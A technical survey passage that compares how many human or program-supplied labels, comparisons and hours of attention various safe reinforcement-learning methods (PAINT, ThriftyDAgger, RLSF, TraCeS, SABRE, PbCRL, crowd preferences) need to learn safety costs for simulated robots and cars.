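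PAINT collects labels for its classifier at each reset. Once a run becomes irreversible it stays that way, so a single point separates the reversible states from the irreversible ones. The labeler can find that point by binary search, judging the middle state, discarding the half whose labels are now known, and repeating. A run of 25,000 steps then takes about 15 judgments instead of 25,000 (log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6).

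The table shows the results, averaged over five repetitions. Figures with an asterisk are calculated.

| Task | Irreversible event | Labels | Resets | Labels per reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Entering a trench | 3,260 | 400* | 8* |
| Tabletop | Dropping a mug out of reach | 1,021 | 80 | 13* |
| Peg insertion | Dropping the peg off the table | 2,083 | 124 | 17* |
| HalfCheetah | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | about 750 | 12* |

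Methods that need a label for every step would have used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for HalfCheetah.

No person supplied these labels. The appendix to *When to Ask for Help* defines irreversibility with simple rules that the simulator can check instantly, such as whether the running robot has tipped beyond a certain angle. It also lists help that the agents received before training, which in the tabletop task included 100 demonstrations and 1,000 examples of irreversible states, about as many as the labels in the table.

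If each label takes five seconds and each reset takes one minute, a person would spend roughly 2.9 hours labeling and 2.1 hours resetting on the peg task. Training ran for about 3 million steps, which would take 83 hours at ten steps per second, with a request for help about every 40 minutes on average. The person would work for five hours but would have to be available for all 83 to keep the robot from sitting idle.

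A person might also need to check on the robot. Xie and colleagues warn that the classifier can misclassify an irreversible state as reversible, especially if such states first appear late in training, so the robot can be stuck without calling for help. PAINT is also unsuitable when the irreversible event is itself the harm, because the robot requests help only after the event, such as the peg falling, has happened.

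### Time on standby

Few of these experiments report both how much the person did and how long they had to be there. Figures with an asterisk in the table are calculated.

| Experiment | Person in control | Time attended |
|---|---|---|
| HACO, steering wheel | 8,316 of 30,000 steps | about 50 minutes |
| HACO, CARLA | not reported | 10 minutes |
| PVP, keyboard | 14,600 of 40,000 steps | not reported |
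| PVP, CARLA | 6,600 of 24,000 steps | up to 30 minutes |
| PVP, *Grand Theft Auto V* | 1,200 of 20,000 steps | 16 minutes |
| ThriftyDAgger, simulated ring | 4,153* of 10,000 steps | not reported |
| ThriftyDAgger, surgical robot | 347* of 1,500 steps | not reported |
| ThriftyDAgger, three simulated robots | 6.1 minutes* | 10.4 minutes*, partly free for other work |
| HG-DAgger, three simulated robots | 8.9 minutes* | 13.2 minutes* |
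| Stop signals | 1,000* signals from a program | no person |
| PAINT, peg insertion | 124 resets by a program | no person |

The gap is widest in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where the person drove for about one minute (calculated) of a 16-minute session. The robot-arm experiments by Lin and colleagues have the same problem.

The other 15 minutes are still work, because the car is safe only if the person would notice a danger. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected number of failures during shared driving, with later failures discounted:

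$$V\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon^{2}}{1-\gamma}K'\Big]$$

Here ε is an upper bound on how often the person makes an unsafe move, κ is an upper bound on how often the person fails to stop an unsafe move by the agent, and *K*′ measures how much freedom the person gives the agent. The limit does not include the takeover rate. With HACO's discount factor of 0.99, increasing κ by 0.001 raises the limit by 0.1 (calculated here), so a lapse of attention matters even in a session with very few takeovers.

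People also find it hard to sustain attention. Li and colleagues had participants rest for at least three hours after each session of nearly an hour, so one person could complete about two sessions in an eight-hour day. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) notes that people may leave before an agent has finished learning, and reports that earlier algorithms learned less well when feedback ended early.

Letting the robot ask for help frees some of this time. In the experiment with three simulated robots, ten participants played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed them. They spent 365 seconds controlling robots with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 533 under HG-DAgger, a saving of 31%. But under HG-DAgger they had to watch for the whole 793-second session, so the calculated saving in attention was 54%. Part of that difference arose because the software took longer to display all three robots at once.

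The free time came in short stretches of about 33 seconds per request (arithmetic). Participants could still play a card game, finding 33 pairs on average, compared with 18 under SafeDAgger, an older method that interrupted them nearly three times as often. Such short stretches would be less useful for work that needs long concentration. Three robots took up 58% of a participant's time, so one person could serve about five before requests began to pile up (arithmetic, assuming that the work grows in proportion to the number of robots).

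## How many safe/unsafe labels does it take to learn a cost function?

In one set of simulated robot and driving tasks, training an agent took from about 650 to 7.9 million safe/unsafe labels. The number varied mainly with how much behavior each label covered, from a single step to a whole run. The labeler can judge recordings between rounds of training, so nobody has to be present while the agent runs. In nearly all the experiments below, a program supplied the labels.

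### Spreading one verdict over many steps

Chirra and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The agent acts for a while, the labeler marks some of its runs, a classifier learns from the labels which steps are unsafe, and the agent trains against the classifier's costs. The cycle repeats until the agent stops improving.

Because a single unsafe state makes a segment unsafe, the probability that the whole segment is safe is the product of the classifier's estimates *p* for each step:

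$$p(\text{segment is safe})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p(s_t,a_t)$$

Adjusting *p* until this formula predicts the labels as well as possible fails on long segments, because multiplying many numbers below 1 gives practically zero. If an untrained classifier gives every step a 0.5 probability of being safe, the product over 1,000 steps is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so the formula predicts that the segment is almost certainly unsafe. When the label is also "unsafe", the prediction is already right and training has nothing to correct, although the classifier has not identified a single unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues tried this approach and found that the corrections to the classifier either vanished or exploded.

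They therefore changed what an "unsafe" label means to the classifier. The correct reading is that at least one step was unsafe, which has probability 1 − ∏*p*. RLSF uses ∏(1 − *p*) instead, as if every step had been unsafe. The calculation then splits into a separate term for each step, and the classifier can learn from single steps that carry their segment's label. With enough data, its best estimate for a step is

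$$p^{*}(s,a)=\frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a)+d_b(s,a)}$$

where *d*₉ (written with a *g* in the formula) is how often the step occurs in safe segments and *d* with a *b* is how often it occurs in unsafe ones. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half.

A truly unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero and RLSF always classifies it as unsafe. But RLSF can also classify a harmless step as unsafe. Suppose a labeler gives each drive a single label, and in six drives the car edges toward the center line to see past a truck, which is harmless. In four of the six, it then overtakes with too little room, and the labeler marks the whole drive unsafe. The other two are marked safe, so the estimate for edging out is 2/(2+4), or 0.33, which is below the 0.5 cutoff, and RLSF wrongly treats the step as unsafe. If the labeler had judged the overtaking as a separate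 segment, edging out would have been in a safe segment all six times. Three more drives in which the car edges out and then waits would also fix the mistake, by raising the estimate to 5/(5+4), or 0.56.

Those three drives may never happen, because an agent that is penalized for edging out learns to stay behind the truck. Chirra and colleagues describe this loop and suspect it contributed to the overcautious policies they got when they kept only the most recent 100,000 steps of feedback, about two rounds' worth.

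Because the learned cost is an overestimate, any policy that keeps it within the threshold also keeps the true cost within the threshold, provided the feedback covers every state and the classifier reaches its best estimate. The agent may earn less reward as a result. In Car Circle, where the overestimate was large, a small increase in the threshold improved the results. But nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance, and raising the threshold by more than that amount removes the guarantee.

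### From 647 labels to 7.9 million

The table shows how many runs the labeling program judged in each of Chirra and colleagues' tasks. In Circle, Pendulum and Swimmer, the agent has to stay within a boundary. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. In Goal and Push, a robot has to avoid obstacles while reaching a target or pushing a block to it. The last three tasks are highway driving. Figures with an asterisk are calculated as if every run lasted its full length. Driving runs end early after a collision or at the end of the road, so their figures are upper limits.

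| Task | Runs labeled | Steps per run | Steps per label | Labels* | Steps covered* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 500 | 500 | 890 | 445,000 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 500 | 500 | 1,063 | 532,000 |
| Biased Pendulum | 3,939 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,939 | 3.9 million |
| Blocked Swimmer | 647 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 647 | 647,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,113 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,113 | 4.1 million |
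| Hopper | 1,925 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,925 | 1.9 million |
| Walker2d | 4,170 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,170 | 4.2 million |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 million | 7.9 million |
| Car Goal | 3,867 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Point Push | 6,409 | 1,000 | 1 | 6.4 million | 6.4 million |
| Car Push | 3,368 | 1,000 | 1 | 3.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Driving, blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | 1 | 624,000 | 624,000 |
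| Driving, two lanes | 2,912 | 100 | 1 | 291,000 | 291,000 |
| Driving, lane change | 3,511 | 100 | 1 | 351,000 | 351,000 |

Point Goal took about 1,900 times as many labels as HalfCheetah, but the labeler had less than twice as many steps to look at.

The Goal and Push experiments used step-by-step labels because the obstacles are small. The robot touches an obstacle for only a few steps, so labeling the whole run unsafe would also mark hundreds of harmless steps as unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, the classifier overestimated the cost far more than in Point Circle, and the agent performed much worse.

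Goal and Push also allow an average of 35 or 40 unsafe steps per run, so an acceptable policy might still hit something in nearly every run. Almost all whole-run labels would then be "unsafe", and the classifier would have few safe runs to compare them with. If each step independently had a 4% chance of being unsafe, 66% of ten-step segments would be safe, but only 1.7% of 100-step segments would be. Real collisions come in clusters, so the true shares of safe segments would be higher. Labeling ten-step segments would have reduced the number of labels for Point Goal to about 789,000, provided the agent didn't need more runs to make up for the less precise labels.

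Chirra and colleagues tested the learned costs by comparing RLSF with an agent trained on the true cost. The comparison favors that agent because it sets the agent's best run against RLSF's average result. RLSF reached about 94% of the agent's return in both Walker2d, with some 4,200 labels, and Point Goal, with 7.9 million. It reached only 45% in Point Push and 50% in Car Push (all percentages calculated), even though those tasks took millions of labels, so using many labels did not make up for a hard task.

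The agents were mostly safe as well. In HalfCheetah, RLSF's agent broke the speed limit on 0.06% of steps. In Point Circle it was out of bounds on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for the agent that knew the true cost. In Car Goal both agents slightly exceeded the threshold of 40.

A learned cost function, like a blocker, can be used with more than one agent. Chirra and colleagues used costs learned with a simple robot called Point to train Doggo, which is harder to control, without any new labels. To make this possible, they had given the classifier only what the robot's sensors detected of the surroundings, leaving out its own speed and acceleration. Doggo earned 74% of the return it earned with the true cost in the Circle task and 83% in the Goal task (calculated), where its average cost was 37, within the limit of 40.

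### When the tolerance is unknown too

RLSF needs the cost threshold in advance. TraCeS, the method of Low and colleagues, learns from its checkpoint labels without being told either the cost or the threshold. A neural network reads the run step by step, keeps a summary of what has happened so far, and estimates the probability that the run is still acceptable. It builds this probability as a product:

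$$P(\text{no violation by the end})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}q_t,\qquad 0\le q_t\le 1$$

Each factor *q* is a violation credit, the number by which one step multiplies the probability. If a step lowers the probability from 1 to 0.5, its credit is 0.5. A credit close to 1 means the step made little difference.

Each step then has a cost of −log *q*, which is 0.69 for a credit of 0.5. The agent's average total cost per run must be at most −log *d*, where *d* is the share of runs that should be acceptable. Low and colleagues set *d* to 0.9, which gives a limit of 0.105. If every other step had zero cost, the agent could take a step with a cost of 0.69 in about 15% of its runs, and about 92% of runs would be acceptable (calculated from these figures). The rule is therefore slightly stricter than necessary, as long as the network's estimates are right.

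This is the same kind of product that collapsed in RLSF. TraCeS adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and no single step can lower the total by more than 7. Most of its training also uses labels at checkpoints along the run. Because the network keeps a summary of the run so far, it can assign the same action different credit depending on what came before. This matters when a run is allowed 25 unsafe steps and one more puts it over the limit. When Low and colleagues compared the learned costs with the simulator's hidden ones, the learned cost usually peaked near the step where the run crossed the limit.

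In their tests on 12 tasks, a program labeled a checkpoint every 20 steps. In the four "Run" tasks, where an agent runs along an avenue between safety boundaries, it labeled one every 5 steps. The table compares the main experiments with a version limited to 1,000 labeled runs. Figures with an asterisk are calculated, again assuming full-length runs.

| Task | Runs labeled | Labels* | Average cost | Average cost with 1,000 runs | Reward kept with 1,000 runs* |
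|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 5,830 | 146,000 | 16.2 | 23.6 | 96% |
| PointCircle2 | 5,465 | 137,000 | 19.8 | 22.1 | 96% |
| CarCircle1 | 4,005 | 100,000 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 91% |
| CarCircle2 | 4,341 | 109,000 | 11.9 | 22.6 | 99% |
| Ant | 4,657 | 233,000 | 19.5 | 16.3 | 87% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,749 | 137,000 | 22.4 | 21.3 | 88% |
| Hopper | 2,993 | 150,000 | 17.1 | 18.0 | 89% |
| Walker2d | 5,735 | 287,000 | 24.1 | 22.6 | 75% |
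| AntRun | 6,521 | 261,000 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 84% |
| BallRun | 2,627 | 53,000 | 24.7 | 24.3 | 91% |
| CarRun | 8,832 | 353,000 | 23.3 | 21.4 | over 99% |
| DroneRun | 3,494 | 140,000 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 96% |

The average cost stayed within 25 on every task, even with the smaller budget. Some repetitions probably exceeded it, since the averages for BallRun and Walker2d are close to the limit. A simpler method that also knew neither the cost nor the threshold met the limit on only 5 of the 12 tasks, with 6,000 or 12,000 labeled runs per task.

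The smaller budget cut the number of labeled runs to about a fifth overall, and the agents earned up to a quarter less reward. So the extra labels mostly improved performance, with diminishing returns. In Walker2d, the reward was about 1,660 with 1,000 labeled runs, 2,210 with 5,735, and 2,330 with 10,000.

These counts leave out the pretraining labels. Low and colleagues also tried skipping the pretraining on four tasks. The agents still met the limit and earned 82% to 98% as much reward as in the main experiments (calculated). The researchers don't report how many runs the program labeled in that test, so TraCeS may have needed more labels during training to make up for the missing ones.

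Low and colleagues also ran RLSF on eight of the tasks and gave it the threshold. TraCeS used fewer labeled runs on six of them. But on three tasks where TraCeS's budget was slightly below RLSF's or about two-thirds of it, RLSF's agents earned at least as much reward at a much lower cost. In Walker2d, for example, RLSF earned a reward of about 2,800 with an average cost of 0.3, while TraCeS earned 2,330 with a cost of 20.7. Having the threshold may account for part of RLSF's lead.

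These RLSF runs also show that the number of labels used in one paper is a poor guide to the number another experiment will need. In Walker2d, RLSF used 4,170 labeled runs in the original paper and 15,227 in the later comparison. The two experiments had different thresholds (0 and 25) and different labels, since the later one used checkpoints.

### Longer footage or more answers

TraCeS can also learn from a single safe/unsafe label at the end of each run, the kind that takes the least effort to give. Low and colleagues tested this on four tasks with 5,000 labels each. The agents met the cost limit in Ant and CarRun, but exceeded it narrowly in AntRun, with an average cost of 26.6, and by much more in HalfCheetah, with 50.8. With checkpoints, 1,000 runs had been enough for all four tasks.

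The single verdicts therefore needed only about a tenth as many labels, but they gave worse results and needed five times as many runs, all of which a person would have had to watch. Labeling checkpoints also takes less work than the label counts suggest. Because violations are irreversible, someone watching HalfCheetah could supply all 50 labels for a run by noting when it first went too far. It makes sense to ask a person who has watched a run when it went wrong as well as whether it did.

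Checkpoints can be too far apart, but the right spacing depends on the task. When Low and colleagues widened the spacing from 20 steps to 40 and 100, Ant did slightly better. Hopper's average cost rose from 18.0 to 24.5 and then 26.3, just over the limit. Walker2d exceeded the limit at both wider spacings and lost about 17% of its reward (calculated). Low and colleagues suggest that a good Walker2d policy runs close to the speed limit, where small errors in assigning cost to the right step make a large difference.

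Another way to tolerate imprecise labels is to average over many pieces of behavior. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a fixed collection of recorded runs, some of which are known to be bad. It draws "bags" of short pieces from the bad runs and from the unlabeled ones, and trains a cost function to score the bags from bad runs higher. Some pieces of a bad run are harmless, as in the overtaking example, but if a bag holds enough pieces, its average cost should still be higher than that of an unlabeled bag. The method can therefore work with a limited number of bad runs if plenty of unlabeled recordings already exist.

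### Choosing which runs to label

RLSF selects runs for labeling if they contain enough unfamiliar states, a method called novelty sampling. To compare states quickly, it multiplies each one by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the plus and minus signs of the result. Similar states usually get the same string of signs, so a state counts as new if no labeled state has the same string. As the agent's behavior settles down, fewer runs qualify, and the number of label requests falls without a preset schedule.

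Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with random selection and with entropy sampling, which picks the runs the classifier is least sure about. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 runs, while the other two methods had a budget of 2,000, spread evenly over training or concentrated near the start. Novelty sampling gave the best results with slightly fewer runs, so it got more out of each label. Entropy sampling beat random selection, and early labels were more useful than evenly spread ones. The results are averages of only three repetitions, and the experiment did not test how many labels the other methods would have needed to match novelty sampling.

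TraCeS instead selects runs by uncertainty. Its network predicts a range of possible costs for each step, and Low and colleagues label the runs whose predicted total cost has the largest spread relative to its average. With 1,000 labeled runs, this selection kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while random selection exceeded the limit on two, Hopper and BallRun. Selecting by uncertainty also gave higher rewards on ten tasks, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repetitions. Random selection was good enough for most of these tasks, so the choice of runs mattered less than the checkpoints did.

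Labels on runs chosen for being unusual don't show how often the agent is unsafe, because the sample isn't representative. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) keeps a separate set of labels to measure that. It works from a fixed set of recordings and uses comparisons between segments. It uses safe/unsafe labels on randomly chosen runs only to calibrate the method. In its experiments, the benchmark's own cost function supplied both the comparisons and the labels. A project that wanted the most informative labels for training and a reliable estimate of the remaining risk would have to collect two separate sets of labels.

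### Asking only about doubtful steps

When novelty sampling picks a run, RLSF collects a label for every segment in it. A few unfamiliar states in Point Goal can therefore lead to 1,000 new labels, most of them for steps the classifier could already label. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) had already introduced a more selective method, SABRE. It collects labels only for actions whose safety is still uncertain, and the number of labels it needs has a proven upper bound.

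SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules for what is safe and discards every rule that contradicts a label. If the remaining rules agree about an action in a given state, it needs no label. If they disagree, the action is in the region of disagreement. SABRE rewards the agent for reaching states where such actions are available, but the agent takes only actions that all the remaining rules classify as safe. Between episodes, the labeler judges the actions in the region of disagreement for the states the agent has seen. Once little disagreement remains, the agent trains for its real task.

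A cost function is harder to learn from yes-or-no labels than from numerical ones. Suppose a robot vacuum is learning how close it may come to a staircase, and its labels show that 100 centimeters is safe and 20 is not. Every distance in between is still uncertain. If the labels were numbers that fell steadily as the robot approached the edge, it could estimate the closest safe distance from a few of them.

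Bennett and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training and always returns a safe policy. With high probability, that policy is also nearly as good as the best safe one, and the number of labels is at most of the order

$$n_{\text{label}}=\tilde{O}\Big(A\,H^{2}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\;d_{\Pi}\,d_{\theta}^{2}\,d_{\text{VC}}\Big)$$

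Here *A* is the number of possible actions, *H* is the number of steps per episode, ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing the target. The three *d* terms measure how varied the agent's possible behavior is, how quickly labels shrink the region of disagreement, and how complex the candidate rules are. The symbol Õ hides constants and some logarithms, so the formula shows how the number of labels grows but can't be used to calculate it.

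SABRE saves the labeler's time but uses more simulator time. Each batch of labels roughly halves the chance that the agent will run into a doubtful state, so the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall. The number of episodes grows at least in proportion to *H*⁴/ε. Cutting ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would double the limit on labels but multiply the limit on episodes by at least ten (arithmetic, ignoring the hidden terms).

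The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The true safety rule is among the candidates, and the agent has at least one policy that it knows to be safe, such as standing still.
- The agent has a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.
- A limited number of policies can between them reach everything that safe behavior can reach.
- Labels shrink the region of disagreement at a reasonable rate.

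The labeler must also always be right. One wrong label would make SABRE discard the true rule, and it might then treat a dangerous action as safe. Bennett and colleagues call the first assumption a major limitation because a neural network trained on camera images, for example, may not be able to represent the true rule.

The SABRE paper's only experiment was a small artificial task with five steps per episode, four actions and 21 underlying states. The agent could learn about safety quickly on a low-reward path or slowly on a high-reward one. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE took the low-reward path first, learned the safety rule, and ended with a nearly optimal policy. It took no unsafe actions, while a standard algorithm with no safety rule took many. SABRE requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered, or about 70 labels if only the actions taken count as encountered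 and about 280 if all four actions in each state do.

In this task the safety rule was a weighted sum of features supplied to the agent, so the software could calculate exactly where the remaining candidate rules disagreed. With a neural network, there is no comparably simple way to check every rule that fits the labels. Chirra and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had adapted SABRE to complex environments. Their method works in those environments, but in Point Goal it used a label for every step of every run it selected.

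## How many comparisons does preference-based safety feedback need?

Two experiments published in 2026 used between 20,000 and 320,000 comparisons per simulated task, and programs, not people, provided all the feedback. Neither experiment establishes the smallest number of comparisons that would have worked. Comparisons alone don't show where "unsafe" begins, so one experiment also used two safe/unsafe labels for every comparison.

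### Ranking without a boundary

Suppose a car overtakes a truck twice, and the two runs have total costs of 1 and 3. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the chance that a labeler calls the first run safer:

$$P(\text{first is safer})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-3}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88$$

The labeler would pick the riskier run about one time in eight. The same would be true if the runs had costs of 31 and 33. Both would then exceed a cost limit of 25, but no number of comparisons between them would show that they do.

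The model also infers the size of the cost difference between two runs from how often labelers disagree about which is better. A program that always picks the run with the lower cost gives the same answer every time, so its answers show only the order of the runs. If an agent produces three runs equally often, with true costs of 0, 10 and 80, the average is 30, which exceeds the limit of 25. A learned cost function that gives them 0, 10 and 40 has the right order, but its average is about 17, so the agent appears safe. Safe/unsafe labels would not expose the error, because both sets of costs put the first two runs below the limit and the third above it.

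Li, Ruan and Geng (2026, not the HACO team) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this kind of error is typical. True safety costs tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few runs are far worse than the rest. This happens because one accident often leads to another. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is likely to be near more of them. Bradley–Terry models tend to learn a more symmetric spread of costs, so they underestimate both the cost of the worst runs and the average cost.

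### Pushing unsafe runs away from the limit

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), learns from records that each contain two runs, one comparison, and a safe/unsafe label for each run. It treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary run that lies exactly on the limit. The learned cost of that imaginary run is set at zero, so for a run with learned cost Ĉ,

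$$P(\text{run is safe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}}$$

This gives the cost function a boundary. To stretch the costs beyond it, PbCRL adds a dead zone of width δ above the limit. During training, a run labeled "unsafe" has to clear the dead zone as well as the limit:

$$P(\text{run is unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}}$$

If an unsafe run has a learned cost of 0.5, the model without a dead zone gives it a 62% chance of being unsafe, so training raises its cost only moderately. With δ = 1, that chance drops to 38%, and training pushes the cost up about 1.6 times as strongly (arithmetic). The formula for safe runs doesn't change, so only the costs on the unsafe side spread out, and the average rises.

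Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone produces a heavier tail. Their proof assumes that training can adjust each run's cost separately, but training a neural network changes many of them at once. The proof also doesn't show that the tail will be the right size, which depends on δ. In Goal, where the cost limit was 20, the agent's average cost was 28.1 with no dead zone, 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1 and 16.5 with δ = 2. The researchers could tell that δ = 1 was the best of these because the simulator provides the true costs. A project with human labelers would have to rely on PbCRL's later adjustment, which tunes δ during the agent's training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share labeled unsafe.

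The table compares PbCRL with a plain Bradley–Terry model on six simulated robot tasks. The last column is calculated by dividing PbCRL's return by that of an agent trained on the true cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost, PbCRL | Average cost, plain model | Return kept by PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 90% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 89% |
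| Goal | 20 | 18.5 | 27.0 | over 99% |
| Push | 35 | 34.9 | 41.9 | 67% |
| Button | 40 | 37.5 | 50.8 | 97% |

The plain model exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks, although it predicted labels about as well as PbCRL did. In Button it was slightly more accurate (82% compared with 80%), yet its agent exceeded the limit by about a quarter. High accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that a learned cost function is safe to train on. RLSF, the method of Chirra and colleagues, stayed well within the limits but earned little reward in the last three tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its use of long segments there, whereas its original results in Goal and Push relied on a label for every step.

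### What 20,000 queries contained

Every method in the robot and driving tasks had a budget of 20,000 queries. PbCRL used 18,000 to train the cost function before the agent started learning, and 2,000 to fine-tune it while the agent trained. If each query covers one pair of runs, the budget comes to 20,000 comparisons and 40,000 safety labels, or 60,000 judgments in total.

Many of those comparisons were redundant, because a comparison adds information only when both runs are safe or both are unsafe. When one run is safe and the other unsafe, their safety labels already show which is safer. If half of all runs were unsafe, half of the pairs would be mixed in this way, and 10,000 of the 20,000 comparisons would be redundant.

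A run in the navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Button) lasts 1,000 steps, so a person would have to watch two runs, or 2,000 steps, to answer each query. The whole budget covers 40 million steps, about five times as many as RLSF's labeler saw in Point Goal. At ten steps per second, that is about 1,100 hours of footage, or 28 weeks of full-time work. These totals are calculated assuming that every run is full length and no run is shown twice.

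A program, rather than a person, supplied the answers from the simulator's true cost and threshold. Li and colleagues used human answers only in a preliminary test on a small language model, taking them from an existing dataset of people's judgments about helpful and harmful responses.

They also tested how wrong comparisons affect the distance between the learned and true distributions of cost. In Goal, flipping 10% of the comparisons raised that distance from 16.8 to 36.8, close to the plain model's 42.7 with no wrong answers. With 30% flipped, PbCRL did slightly worse than the plain model. The benefit of the dead zone therefore depends on fairly reliable answers, and a budget for human labelers might have to cover asking some questions more than once.

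Li and colleagues gave PbCRL 20,000 queries and did not try other budgets, so it might have worked with far fewer.

### Does pretraining save labels?

Pretraining cut the number of queries during the agent's training by 90%, but the total was fixed at 20,000. Testing whether pretraining saves labels overall would have required finding the smallest total that works with and without it.

Their results allow a rough check of whether the timing matters. The plain Bradley–Terry agent received all its labels online, during training. PbCRL without a dead zone uses essentially the same model but gets most of its labels before training. In Goal, the average cost was 27.0 with online labels and 28.1 with pretraining, and the returns were 24.3 and 24.6. The results in Push were just as close. The check is imperfect because PbCRL also has a training term that encourages more varied cost estimates. Still,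 collecting most of the labels earlier seems to have made little difference, so pretraining appears to change when labels are collected without reducing how many are needed.

The labels collected during training were still useful. When Li and colleagues left them out, the average cost rose from 18.5 to 22.7 in Goal and from 34.9 to 37.5 in Push, above the limit in both. Leaving them out also appears to have reduced the total from 20,000 queries to 18,000, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from losing recent labels and how much from having fewer labels overall.

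The timing of queries matters a great deal for human labelers. The online stage took about 3.5 hours of computing, or 6.3 seconds for each of its 2,000 queries. Watching one pair takes 200 seconds at ten steps per second, so training would have to pause for about 110 hours of viewing, or 1,100 hours if all 20,000 queries came during training. Several people could label the offline runs in parallel beforehand, and a laboratory could reuse the labels for its next agent. Pretraining could lower the total amount of labeling through this reuse, though Li and colleagues didn't test it.

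The offline stage also had a hidden requirement, the true cost function. The experiments gave this function to PPO-Lag, the learning algorithm that produced the runs. A real project would turn to comparisons because it has no such function, so it would need another source of runs. If nearly all of those runs were obviously safe or obviously reckless, the labels would provide little information about behavior near the limit.

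### When people compare more than safety

In PbCRL, the labeler judges only which run is safer. Most existing preference data records which run somebody likes better, and safety is only part of the reason. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, tried to recover safety information from such mixed preferences. Their simulated users each want something different, such as a particular speed or direction, but all dislike the same unsafe states. The software has no record of what any user wants or which answers were about safety.

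The method first infers what a user wants from a set of 16 comparisons by that user. It then learns a skill, meaning a way of behaving, for each kind of user. For a new task, a second policy learns which skill to use at each step, using only a reward that ignores safety. Every skill comes from users who avoid unsafe states, so combinations of skills should avoid them too.

Lin and Brown drew 5,000 sets of 16 pairs of short clips, or 80,000 pairs, for each of six environments. Two or four simulated users then judged every pair. The table compares the resulting budgets with PbCRL's. Figures with an asterisk are calculated assuming each clip is played once per judgment, at ten steps per second.

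| Experiment | Comparisons | Steps per clip | Steps watched* | Viewing time* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbCRL, navigation tasks | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 million | 1,110 hours |
| Crowd preferences, Reach | 320,000* | 16 | 10 million | 280 hours |
| Crowd preferences, Run, Circle and HalfCheetah | 160,000* | 64 | 20 million | 570 hours |
| Crowd preferences, Ant and Swimmer | 320,000* | 64 | 41 million | 1,140 hours |

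Ant took 16 times as many comparisons as a PbCRL task but about the same viewing time, because its clips were much shorter. Using more, shorter clips does add decision time, however. At two seconds per answer, 320,000 comparisons would take another 178 hours, which is substantial for Reach, where each clip lasts only 1.6 seconds.

Answers are harder to interpret when users judge task performance and safety together. In Run, a ball earns up to 1 point per step for moving at the speed a user wants, and loses 10 for each step outside two boundary lines. A 64-step clip at exactly the right speed with one unsafe step scores 54. If the user wants a speed of 5, a safe clip in which the ball stands still scores about 5 (both scores are calculated). The user prefers the unsafe clip, so software that treated this preference as a safety judgment would learn that the unsafe clip is safer.

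Lin and Brown prove that every user will prefer every safe clip to every unsafe one if the penalty exceeds twice the clip length multiplied by the largest task reward per step. That threshold works out to 128 in Run, but they used a penalty of 10 because larger ones made it much harder for the agents to explore. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover their experiment, and the good results there depend on most answers still favoring safety.

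To measure how much mixing hurt performance, they also trained agents on comparisons that were only about safety. In the next table, a reward of 1 matches a method that knew the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 matches an agent that ignored safety. The figures are averages over the six environments.

| What the agent learned from | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
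| Mixed comparisons, one learned reward added to the task reward | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Mixed comparisons, skills (two versions) | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

Skill learning recovered about half of the reward lost by mixing, but the narrow question still gave the best results, so a project that collects new answers should ask about safety directly. Mixed answers are worth using mainly when they have already been collected.

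Either kind can serve more than one task. In Ant and Swimmer, Lin and Brown used one set of labels for 40 tasks, each with a different direction of travel. That is 8,000 comparisons per task, less than half the number PbCRL used for one task.

With fewer sets of comparisons, safety deteriorated while task performance fell only slightly. Randomly flipping answers had a similar effect. This is probably because a user's goal affects almost every answer, while safety affects only answers about pairs in which at least one clip is unsafe. A labeling budget may therefore be large enough for the agent to perform its task well but too small for it to act safely.

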